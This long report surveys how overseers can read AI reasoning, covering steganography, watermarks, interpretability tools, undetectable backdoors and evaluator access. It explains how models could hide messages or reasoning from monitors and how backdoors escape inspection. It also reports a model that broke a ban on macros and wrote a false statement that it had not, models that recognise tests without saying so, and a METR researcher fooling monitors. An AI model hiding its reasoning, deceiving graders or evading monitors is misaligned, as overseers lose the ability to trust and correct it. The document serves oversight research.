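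Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but found no sign that Argon spontaneously obscures its reasoning. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning traces, it also found that Argon had no more control over them than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Building a more capable model may therefore not inevitably bring a large jump in control like Astra's, although the companies' tests differ too much to settle this.

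### Whether illegibility protects anyone

Hard-to-read reasoning could in principle make a model harder for a rival to copy. The features that help a weak monitor follow a trace may also help a weaker model learn from it, and Roytburg and colleagues present legibility as useful for both. But they tested whether small models could use a trace to finish a problem, not whether the models could learn lasting skills from it, so their results don't show how much protection an obscure trace would give.

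Unreadable reasoning would also add little protection for a developer that already withholds its traces, because the obscurity would matter only if a rival obtained the raw text. Latent reasoning leaves no text to steal, but a rival could still train on the model's answers and code.

None of the developers appears to have made its traces less legible for security. OpenAI describes the decline in legibility as a problem it is trying to understand and reverse. Kahn says recurrent depth is attractive because it reduces the computing power needed for each request. The evidence so far suggests that less legible reasoning is a by-product of training stronger and cheaper models.

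The harm to overseers is much clearer. A developer that withholds a readable trace can still run its own monitors on the trace, and it can show the text to investigators, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. If the model compresses its reasoning too far or never writes it down, the developer can't read it either. This might benefit only a model that is trying to deceive its developer.

Outside overseers already have less information to work with. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra, it found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it had planned to use for monitoring were missing on long hacking tasks.

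## Hidden messages and watermarks

A monitor can flag a reasoning trace that is empty or full of private shorthand. It gets no such warning sign if a model uses steganography to hide a message inside text that looks ordinary. Overseers can use the same idea to watermark AI-written text with a mark that only they can detect.

### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) set out the standard version of the hidden-message problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden notices any sign of a hidden message, the plan fails.

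Encryption would not help the prisoners, because the warden can refuse to deliver a page of scrambled letters. He can't read it, but he can see that they are hiding something.

In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons later summarised a result about prisoners who are allowed to attach codes showing that nobody has altered their messages. The prisoners can give up some of that protection to make room for a hidden message, without changing the visible one. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard for the warden as breaking the cryptography it relies on.

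An AI overseer is in the warden's position and can block an encrypted file it can't read. The prisoners might be two agents, or a single model that leaves notes in its own trace and reads them a few lines later.

### When a message is well hidden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined how closely a message must blend in. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the warden knows everything about the method except the prisoners' key. Let P(m) be the probability of a message m when the prisoners are hiding nothing, and Q(m) its probability when they are hiding something. The method is ε-secure if

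D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log₂[P(m)/Q(m)] ≤ ε

where the sum covers every possible message. D is called the *relative entropy*, and it measures how different the two kinds of message are statistically. For each ordinary message, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that message is when nothing is hidden, then averages the results. If D is 0, the two kinds have identical statistics and the warden can only guess. Cachin calls this perfect security.

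Even a small difference between ordinary and message-bearing letters becomes easier to detect as prisoners send more of them. Suppose nine in ten message-bearing letters look like ordinary ones, while one in ten contains a phrase that no innocent prisoner would write. D is then log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Cachin showed that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a share 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, which is 90% here. But if the prisoners send 20 message-bearing letters, the chance that all of them get through is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

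The definition also depends on which messages count as ordinary. If all ordinary messages looked random, encrypted text would be perfectly hidden among them, but Cachin notes that no warden would let prisoners send random-looking messages. An overseer that lets agents routinely exchange files it can't read has given up this advantage, because encrypted text no longer stands out.

Steganography has stronger theoretical support than obfuscation. No obfuscator can hide every program perfectly, but cryptographers have proved that messages can be hidden from any reader with a feasible amount of computing time. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that the sender can produce realistic ordinary messages.

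Overseers have trouble applying Cachin's definition to reasoning traces because they would need to know what innocent traces look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that nobody can collect traces that are certain to be innocent without already being able to tell which ones hide something. Normal reasoning also varies between models, so traces from one model are a poor standard for another. Strange wording is weak evidence of a hidden message, since it can be a harmless side effect of training.

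### What language models can hide

Hiding a message is much easier for a model than hiding its reasoning, because it only has to work information it already has into some text. To hide its reasoning, a model has to calculate something new, store each step in text about another subject, and read the steps back to continue. It would need to do this to work out a complicated plan without a monitor noticing.

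*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested how well models could do each when told to. Of 34 models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at hiding a given sequence of numbers. It hid sequences of eight digits perfectly, but no model managed 16 or more. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not notice the hidden numbers.

Hidden reasoning almost never worked. Karpov gave five models problems that they could solve by writing out their reasoning but not by answering immediately. The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and problem type, and usually zero. The models generally did better when they wrote 400 full stops before answering, which gave them room to compute but stored no information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops but not with hidden reasoning, and the reverse never happened.

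Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, also tried training models to hide messages and reasoning. When they rewarded a Qwen model for good attempts, it learned within about a hundred training steps to hide a given message. It never reliably learned to hide its reasoning. After 760 training steps, it recorded 69% of the hidden reasoning steps correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

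Training models on finished examples worked better. But the models that learned hidden reasoning this way needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training as they did to learn to hide messages, and several others never learned it within the researchers' budget.

The exception was a repetitive cover task that made hiding information unusually convenient. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 succeeded on it when given just instructions and examples. It got 92% of the hidden answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. A large Qwen model learned to use the hiding method it had been shown even when the researchers rewarded only the correct final answer. Schulz and colleagues warn that real agents' transcripts also contain many convenient places to hide information, and that monitors should examine these closely.

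Overall, these results are good news for overseers. Schulz and colleagues say nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning of this kind in a production model. The researchers asked or trained the models to hide things, so the results should overstate what would happen by accident. The hidden tasks were also far simpler than planning a theft or an escape.

However, the two studies gave the leading commercial models only instructions and examples, without training them, and in each setting the more capable models were the ones that succeeded. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra. Newer models are getting better at related skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks it among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

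### The paraphrase test

An overseer that can't find a hidden message may still be able to destroy it by rewording the text. Postal censors used to do this. One changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The two words mean the same to an ordinary reader, but the recipient evidently cared which one was used.

The rewording test for encoded reasoning, known as the *paraphrase test*, uses the same idea. One version has four steps:

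1. The developer collects traces from the model it wants to check.
2. Another model rewords them while keeping their apparent meaning.
3. The developer takes two copies of the base model, the version from before it learned to reason at length. It trains one copy on the original traces and the other on the reworded ones.
4. It compares the two copies' scores on the same problems. A lower score for the second copy would suggest encoded reasoning.

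Anthropic ran this test on Claude Opus 4.6 with 11,000 maths traces, and the two copies scored about the same on competition problems. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths traces. The test took so many resources that Anthropic ran it on an unfinished version of the model, though it expected similar results for the final one. The result is also weak evidence about traces on other subjects, such as hacking.

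Anwar and colleagues argue that this test can miss hidden content if the rewording preserves it, or if the base model fails to learn the code from a limited number of examples. They add that the test can also raise a false alarm if the rewording drops real steps of the argument, or makes the traces harder to learn from for reasons unrelated to hidden content.

Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult. According to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), the paraphraser must be too weak to read and preserve the hidden information. But a weak paraphraser is more likely to garble a difficult proof, so suitable paraphrasers may become harder to find as models write more advanced reasoning.

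A cheaper version needs no retraining. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, reword a trace and measure how likely the model still is to give its original answer. If that probability is p with the original trace and q with the reworded one, their score is

(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p)

The score is 0 if rewording makes no difference and approaches −1 as q approaches zero. If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, the score is about −0.84. A fall from 90% to 80% gives −0.36, so a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Liu and colleagues compare each model with a healthy baseline, and their set of measures could identify models they had trained to use encoded reasoning.

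### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues suggest a different test, which measures how much a trace helps different models with a task. The overseer gives the same trace to the model that wrote it and to a trusted model of similar ability. Suppose the trace raises the first model's accuracy from 40% to 90%, but the trusted model's only from 40% to 60%. The gains are 50 and 20 percentage points, and the difference of 30 points is the *steganographic gap*. Dividing the gap by the first model's gain gives 0.6, so roughly 60% of the useful information in the trace was available only to the model that wrote it.

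In one experiment, the researchers trained models to reason in a private vocabulary. On this scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.92 when the trusted model did not know the vocabulary and close to zero when both readers were the same model. In a related test, the gap shrank when the trusted model had more time to think, because it worked out some of the code words.

This test doesn't need a definition of normal text, but it does need a trusted model about as capable as the suspect one, which a developer testing its strongest model may not have. The overseer also has to choose the right task. When the researchers disguised the words in some traces but left the numbers readable, the gap was near zero for solving maths problems and large for spotting remarks about being tested. The test will also miss a hidden message that affects behaviour only weeks later.

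### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden signal that shows where something came from. Its users don't need to keep its existence secret, so an opponent usually tries to remove it rather than detect it.

One much-studied watermark for AI text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the fact that a language model often has several reasonable choices for its next token. As *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) describes it, for each new token the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the marked list. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a token from that list. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the marked tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that this does not require access to the model.

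If a text has N tokens, each list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, and S of the tokens are marked, the standard test computes

z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose an overseer checks 200 tokens and each list covers half of the vocabulary. If each token in text without a watermark has an independent one-in-two chance of being on its list, the text should contain about 100 listed tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the overseer finds 130, then z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. Only about one in 75,000 texts without a watermark would have a count of 130 or more.

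The overseer declares a text watermarked if z exceeds a chosen threshold, a procedure that *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) still uses. The usual bell-curve approximation would put the chance in this example at about 1 in 90,000 instead of 1 in 75,000, which slightly overstates the evidence. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z test produces more false alarms than expected. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 75,000, someone who checked a million human-written texts of this length would wrongly flag about 13.

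These systems can identify a long, unedited passage with high confidence but do much worse on short ones. If 26 of 40 tokens are marked, the share is still 65%, but z is only 6/√10 ≈ 1.9, which unmarked text reaches fairly often. Text that leaves the model little choice, such as a standard legal clause, also has less room for a watermark. A stronger watermark helps, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that it lowers text quality.

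Watermarks are also vulnerable to editing. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that detection needs a long enough stretch of text that is close to what the watermarked model wrote. Thorough rewording, which helps overseers destroy hidden messages, may leave no such stretch, so it also helps copiers destroy watermarks.

### Who holds the key

Watermarks and the prisoners' messages are both patterns that look like ordinary text to anyone without the key. A model that shares the key with an accomplice can use such a pattern to hide messages from its overseer, but an overseer who has the key can find evidence in the text that other readers can't see.

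A watermark may help to catch a hostile reader afterwards, though it doesn't stop them from reading or copying the text. Cachin describes a variant called *fingerprinting*, in which the seller puts a different mark in each copy so that the seller can trace an illegal copy to the buyer of the original. An AI developer could in principle use such marks to identify text that a rival had collected for distillation, unless the rival reworded it first.

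The developer also has to decide who else gets the key. If it keeps the key private, teachers, publishers and regulators have to rely on the developer to tell them whether a text is marked. If it publishes the key, anyone can check a text, but they can also see which words to replace to remove the mark, or add the mark to something a person wrote. A checking service would let outsiders test a text without seeing the key, though they would still have to trust whoever ran it.

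## Reading the model's internals

An overseer who suspects that a model's text is incomplete, coded or misleading can look at the numbers inside the model instead. Researchers can now turn some of these numbers into words, and in a few tests they have recovered reasoning that a model never wrote down. But these methods make mistakes, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any feasible inspection.

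### Weights and activations

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same for every user until the developer updates the model. Its activations change with each piece of text. For each token, the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers use as shared memory. Each layer reads the list, does a calculation using its weights and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token it could write next.

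Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record every activation. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean.

### A compiled program with no source code

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network, such as a language model, calculates its answers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared this to reverse engineering a compiled program.

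| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Machine instructions | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture, the arrangement of the layers |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | A neuron, or a pattern across many neurons |

The comparison gives a reason to think the task is possible. Like a program's code, a model's weights describe what it does on every input, so a reader does not have to test inputs one at a time. Activations have no labels, so a researcher has to work out what each one stands for, much as a reader of decompiled code has to work out what "param_1" means.

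Most programs keep each variable in its own place in memory, but many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things. This makes models harder to read in one respect, because the researcher has to find meaningful patterns across neurons before naming them.

For overseers, a more important difference is that a compiled program began as source code, which the vendor still has. AI developers write the training program and choose the data, but training then adjusts billions of weights automatically, and nobody writes down how the finished model works. Mozilla can demand the source code of an add-on, but an AI developer has no readable original to hand over, and repeating the training would at best produce the same unreadable weights.

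This illegibility gives the developer little protection in return. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without understanding them.

### Decoding a coded trace

A *probe* is a small formula that estimates from an activation whether some concept is present. To build one for the astronaut Sally Ride, a researcher can record the model's activations as it processes her name, subtract its activations for random words, and then check how closely later activations point in the direction of the difference. The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. It ranks the whole vocabulary, so unlike a probe, it can reveal concepts the researcher didn't think to look for.

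In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried both on a model that reasoned in a cipher. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still answered in English. They tested it on 50 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born?", and it got 72% right.

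The researchers then tried to recover the reasoning from the activations without using any knowledge of the code. At each position, they took the token the logit lens ranked most likely. They then dropped repeats and had a small language model turn the rest into a paragraph, which a larger model scored against the true reasoning. The English words were clearest around layer 58 of the model's 80, and the scores improved when the researchers kept only high-confidence tokens. Probes also worked, and they worked best around layer 20.

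The reconstructions were mostly readable but contained errors that could mislead an investigator. In a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the model's trace correctly named Hillary Clinton, but the reconstruction began with her predecessor, Condoleezza Rice, and switched to Clinton partway through. Another gave Ride's birthplace as Sacramento, although the trace gave only the state.

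ROT-13 is also an easy case, because an overseer could decode the text without looking inside the model. Fang and Marks trained the model on coded copies of its own English reasoning, so its middle layers may have kept working in English. They warn that a code that developed during ordinary training could be more complex and correspond less neatly to English.

### Recovering reasoning that was never written

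Latent reasoning produces no text to decode, but its steps may be recognisable in the activations. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two experimental model designs, Coconut and CODI. At each reasoning step, these models feed their last activation straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained four small models this way, none with much more than a billion parameters, and gave them school arithmetic problems.

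One problem asked how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The expected calculation is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the researchers converted one model's latent steps into token scores, 30, 40 and 70 each scored highest at some step, in that order.

Depending on the model, the search found a complete set of expected steps for 65% to 93% of the problems the model solved, compared with 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. It found steps taken from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time. In these tests, the search could also use numbers from the question. When it could not, the success rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because those models mostly stored results and not the numbers used to compute them.

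Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover steps without knowing the solution. They guessed which calculation a latent step represented, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed as the guess predicted. On the most readable model, this method recovered the full working for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. But these models had learned from written solutions, and a model that learned latent reasoning another way might not store its steps as recognisable numbers.

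The evidence is less encouraging for recurrent depth, the design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined Huginn-3.5B, an openly available model that runs four of its layers repeatedly. With 16 repeats, each token goes through 68 layers. The study tested the model on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, 6 should become prominent before 7. In the 67 problems analysed, the intermediate and final results became more prominent together during the early repeats, with the final result generally ahead.

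The findings also depended heavily on the tool. On the last of the four repeated layers, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while a decoder that used the model's own closing layers produced digits from the same activations.

Huginn may have done little hidden reasoning. Without written reasoning, it scored under 5% on a set of school maths problems, however many repeats it ran. With written reasoning, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. The study is therefore weak evidence of what these tools would find in a much stronger model. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes other research in which the repeated layers of models like Huginn settled into a regular cycle, which might give researchers something stable to study.

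Ordinary language models also reason a little between tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool for studying this, the *Jacobian lens*, and applies it to Anthropic's models. The lens averages over a thousand texts to estimate how an activation in a given layer tends to affect what the model writes, both immediately and later.

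In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered 8 without writing "spider", but the word appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps like this changed the answer to match the new concept 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

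A successful swap gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it shows that the model was using the concept. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* points out that probes sometimes recover information a model does not need for its task.

The lens still misses much of what happens in a model, since the patterns it reads make up at most 10% of the variation in the activations. When a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no character count. A count appeared only when the researchers asked for it or asked a question that depended on it. A monitor that relied on the lens could overlook things a model does automatically.

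### Turning activations into sentences

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of model auditing. An overseer can ask an oracle whether the other model believes it is being tested, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

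An activation oracle's answers can be wrong or vague. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues add in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that an oracle may just be reconstructing the text the model was processing, which makes its skill hard to measure. Their improved training made the oracles only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's expressed confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Activation monitors of any kind can also fail if someone deliberately tries to evade them.

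Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* do not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

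Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect score is 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used this method to check Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, a programming feature. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The decoded descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

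The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They decoded 50 random tokens from each transcript into descriptions and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Because 5% is barely higher than the rate for ordinary sessions, an evaluation that only just exceeded it is weak evidence that the model recognised the test.

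Nobody can check these readings against what the model believed. But the rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the internal pattern associated with tests, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this. Agents with the tool could identify the cause without seeing the model's training data.

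The descriptions often include false details, such as quotations that are not in the text, so the researchers put more trust in themes that recur over several tokens. Each description also runs to about 500 tokens, so decoding every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A company could use this method to investigate one suspicious session, but not to monitor millions. Probes need much less compute and are better suited to continuous monitoring.

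### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their method would reveal a backdoor, because a model may store the trigger in a form that does not translate into words.

Some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The model otherwise works normally and passes the bank's accuracy tests.

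The proofs cover classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and each rests on an unproved assumption.

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The full model and its training data | Models built on random Fourier features, an older technique that passes data through random wave functions | A noisy-equation problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
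| The full model and its training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many measurements (sparse PCA) is hard |

A tester who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. In a stronger result, no efficient test can tell the two models apart even when the tester has full access to them. Indistinguishability obfuscation provides the same kind of guarantee for programs.

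Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the full-access result for large language models, and they left open whether it holds for other popular training methods. They also discussed defences that work without finding the backdoor. The customer could demand proof that the training was honest, including its random choices, or could add random noise to every input, though adding noise requires knowing roughly how much the attacker alters an application. A little extra training may not help, since some of these backdoors survive it.

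### Catching a backdoor in use

A monitor that watches a model at work has an advantage over an inspector, because it sees the input that sets the backdoor off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this case at the Alignment Research Center. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and a source of inputs.
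2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that disagrees with f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the complete function in either case. If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d × ε, where d is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions of the chosen type can produce every combination of answers. If d is 1,000 and the alteration affects one input in a million, d × ε is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. The defender learns from other examples what the answer should be, compares it with the answer the function gives, and takes a majority vote over several attempts.

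With realistic computing time, the result depends on the type of function. Christiano and colleagues proved that any type that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, though the reverse does not always hold. For moderately sized decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once if all inputs are equally likely.

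Polynomial-size circuits, which can represent almost any efficient program, have no efficient defence against backdoors if indistinguishability obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool are possible. An obfuscator strong enough to protect a vendor's secrets could therefore also hide a backdoor from a monitor that has the whole program and the input that triggers the backdoor.

Large neural networks can in principle imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. The theorem does not rule out a defence for the networks that ordinary training produces, which may have more structure than the worst case. But the game also favours the defender, because the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

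### Secret weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret. An attacker who had the weights could run the model without the developer's monitors, train away its refusals, and try out ways of manipulating it without anyone noticing. With only an account, they have to send every attempt through the developer's servers. Keeping weights secret does not prevent distillation, however, and neither does withholding traces.

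Keeping weights secret also shuts out honest inspectors, because probes, lenses and oracles all need the model's activations. Fang and Marks found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could use ROT-13 on request, which none of the open models they tried could do legibly, but they had to leave it out of their study because its weights were closed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for open models but not for Claude. They also report that one of their experiments on Opus 4.6 appears impossible to reproduce through the public API, so outsiders could not even confirm the behaviour they were explaining.

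The backdoor proofs show that if digital signatures are secure, a developer or a rogue employee could plant a backdoor in any classifier that outsiders could never find by sending queries. The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden even from testers with full access cover only models much simpler than Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so inspecting a modern model's weights might still reveal one. Outsiders who worry about a backdoor therefore lack the access they would most need to find it.

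Outside researchers can study downloadable models, but a clean result on one model does not show that another is clean. Developers can inspect their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, though this does not help anyone who distrusts the developer.

On balance, there is a good case against publishing the weights of the most capable models. A leak is irreversible, an attacker can use the weights without understanding them, and the tools inspectors would use are still unreliable. The case for barring all outside inspection is much weaker, because an inspector could examine activations on the developer's machines without taking a copy of the weights.

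## Giving overseers a readable copy

The case for obfuscation depends on overseers having a readable copy of whatever the owner hides, or being able to manage without one. Many overseers still need a copy, because Microsoft's Project Ire, which works without source code, missed most of the malicious files in its harder test. Anyone designing a scheme for sharing one has to decide who holds it, how to check that it matches the artifact in use, and what happens if it leaks.

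### Source escrow and private review

In *source escrow*, a software vendor deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if the vendor goes out of business or stops maintaining the product. This helps a customer who needs to keep the software running, but it does little for one worried about a backdoor, because under a typical contract nobody studies the deposit until the vendor has failed. The deposit may also be incomplete or several versions old if nobody has checked it by building the program from it. An escrow company that holds many vendors' code is also an attractive target for thieves.

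In a private source review, the vendor lets an outsider read the code under a confidentiality agreement. The security firm NCC Group (2025) describes such a review for Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' private data with AI in its cloud. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project. A stage that included reading the source code of one of the system's servers took 44 of those days, and a public summary took 15.

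Few vendors could afford such a review for every update. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), warns that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes it. The public also has to trust that the company runs the code the reviewers read.

### Reproducible builds

A readable copy can mislead an overseer if it differs from what people run. In 2024, an attacker planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Part of the backdoor was in a build script that came with the release files but was missing from the public repository.

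A *reproducible build* always produces exactly the same file from the same source code, tools and instructions. An auditor can therefore build the program and compare the result with the version that customers receive, as Mozilla's reviewers do with add-ons. Making a build reproducible takes some work, because build tools often insert the date or the name of a folder.

The source doesn't have to be public. A vendor can show it to one auditor, who builds the program and publishes a hash of the result. Each customer can then hash their own copy and check that it matches the auditor's build, without seeing the source. The vendor could even ship an obfuscated version, provided the auditor could repeat the obfuscation exactly. So for ordinary software, a vendor can let an overseer read the source while hostile readers have only the shipped file.

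A match does not show that the source is harmless, so the auditor still has to search it for backdoors. The build tools must be trustworthy too. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how a doctored compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source was clean.

### Secrets on a server and confidential computing

Customers can't hash a program that runs only on the vendor's server, and the vendor could show an auditor one version while running another. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to address this:

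1. A chip loads the program into a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
2. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version an auditor approved.
4. If they match, the outsider sends the program its data.

Google tried this in August 2026 on a Gemini Flash Lite model, with partners that included Singapore's AI Safety Institute, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes. Such tests used to require the evaluators to hand over their questions or the developer to hand over its weights. In the pilot, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

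This makes the evaluation fairer, but it does not give the evaluators a readable copy of anything. The same hardware could in principle run an overseer's program on secret traces or activations and release only the findings. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

The guarantee depends on the chip, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from this kind of hardware. In Google's pilot, the developer also ran the cloud.

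| Arrangement | Who holds the readable copy | How an outsider can check it | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source escrow | The vendor and the escrow company | Build the program from the deposit | The deposited source |
| Private source review | The vendor, and the reviewer for a time | Only by trusting the vendor, unless the build is reproducible | Whatever the reviewer took away |
| Reproducible build from private source | The vendor and the auditor | Compare hashes | The source |
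| Secret kept on a server | The vendor | No direct check | The secret, if someone breaks into the server |
| Confidential computing | The owner | Compare the hash that the chip signed | Whatever the chip was protecting |
| Access to raw reasoning traces | The developer and the evaluator | Mostly by trusting the developer | The shared traces |

### METR's access to raw traces

Reasoning traces are harder to verify than programs. A model can write a different trace each time it works on the same problem, so an evaluator cannot check a trace by regenerating it and comparing the two.

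METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access in a pilot assessment in February and March 2026. *Progress Report* (METR, 2026) describes how METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to Davies and Bearman, the companies also shared the models' raw chains of thought under agreed terms.

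METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broad access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which are the human equivalent of a reasoning trace. This is good evidence that readable traces are valuable, and METR could not have produced it from outside the company.

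METR still had to take some things on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, with auditors at the lower levels relying more on what the company tells them. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

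### The terms developers offer

Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators raw traces when this is "proportionate" to a specific assurance objective, so the company decides case by case.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those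 categories.

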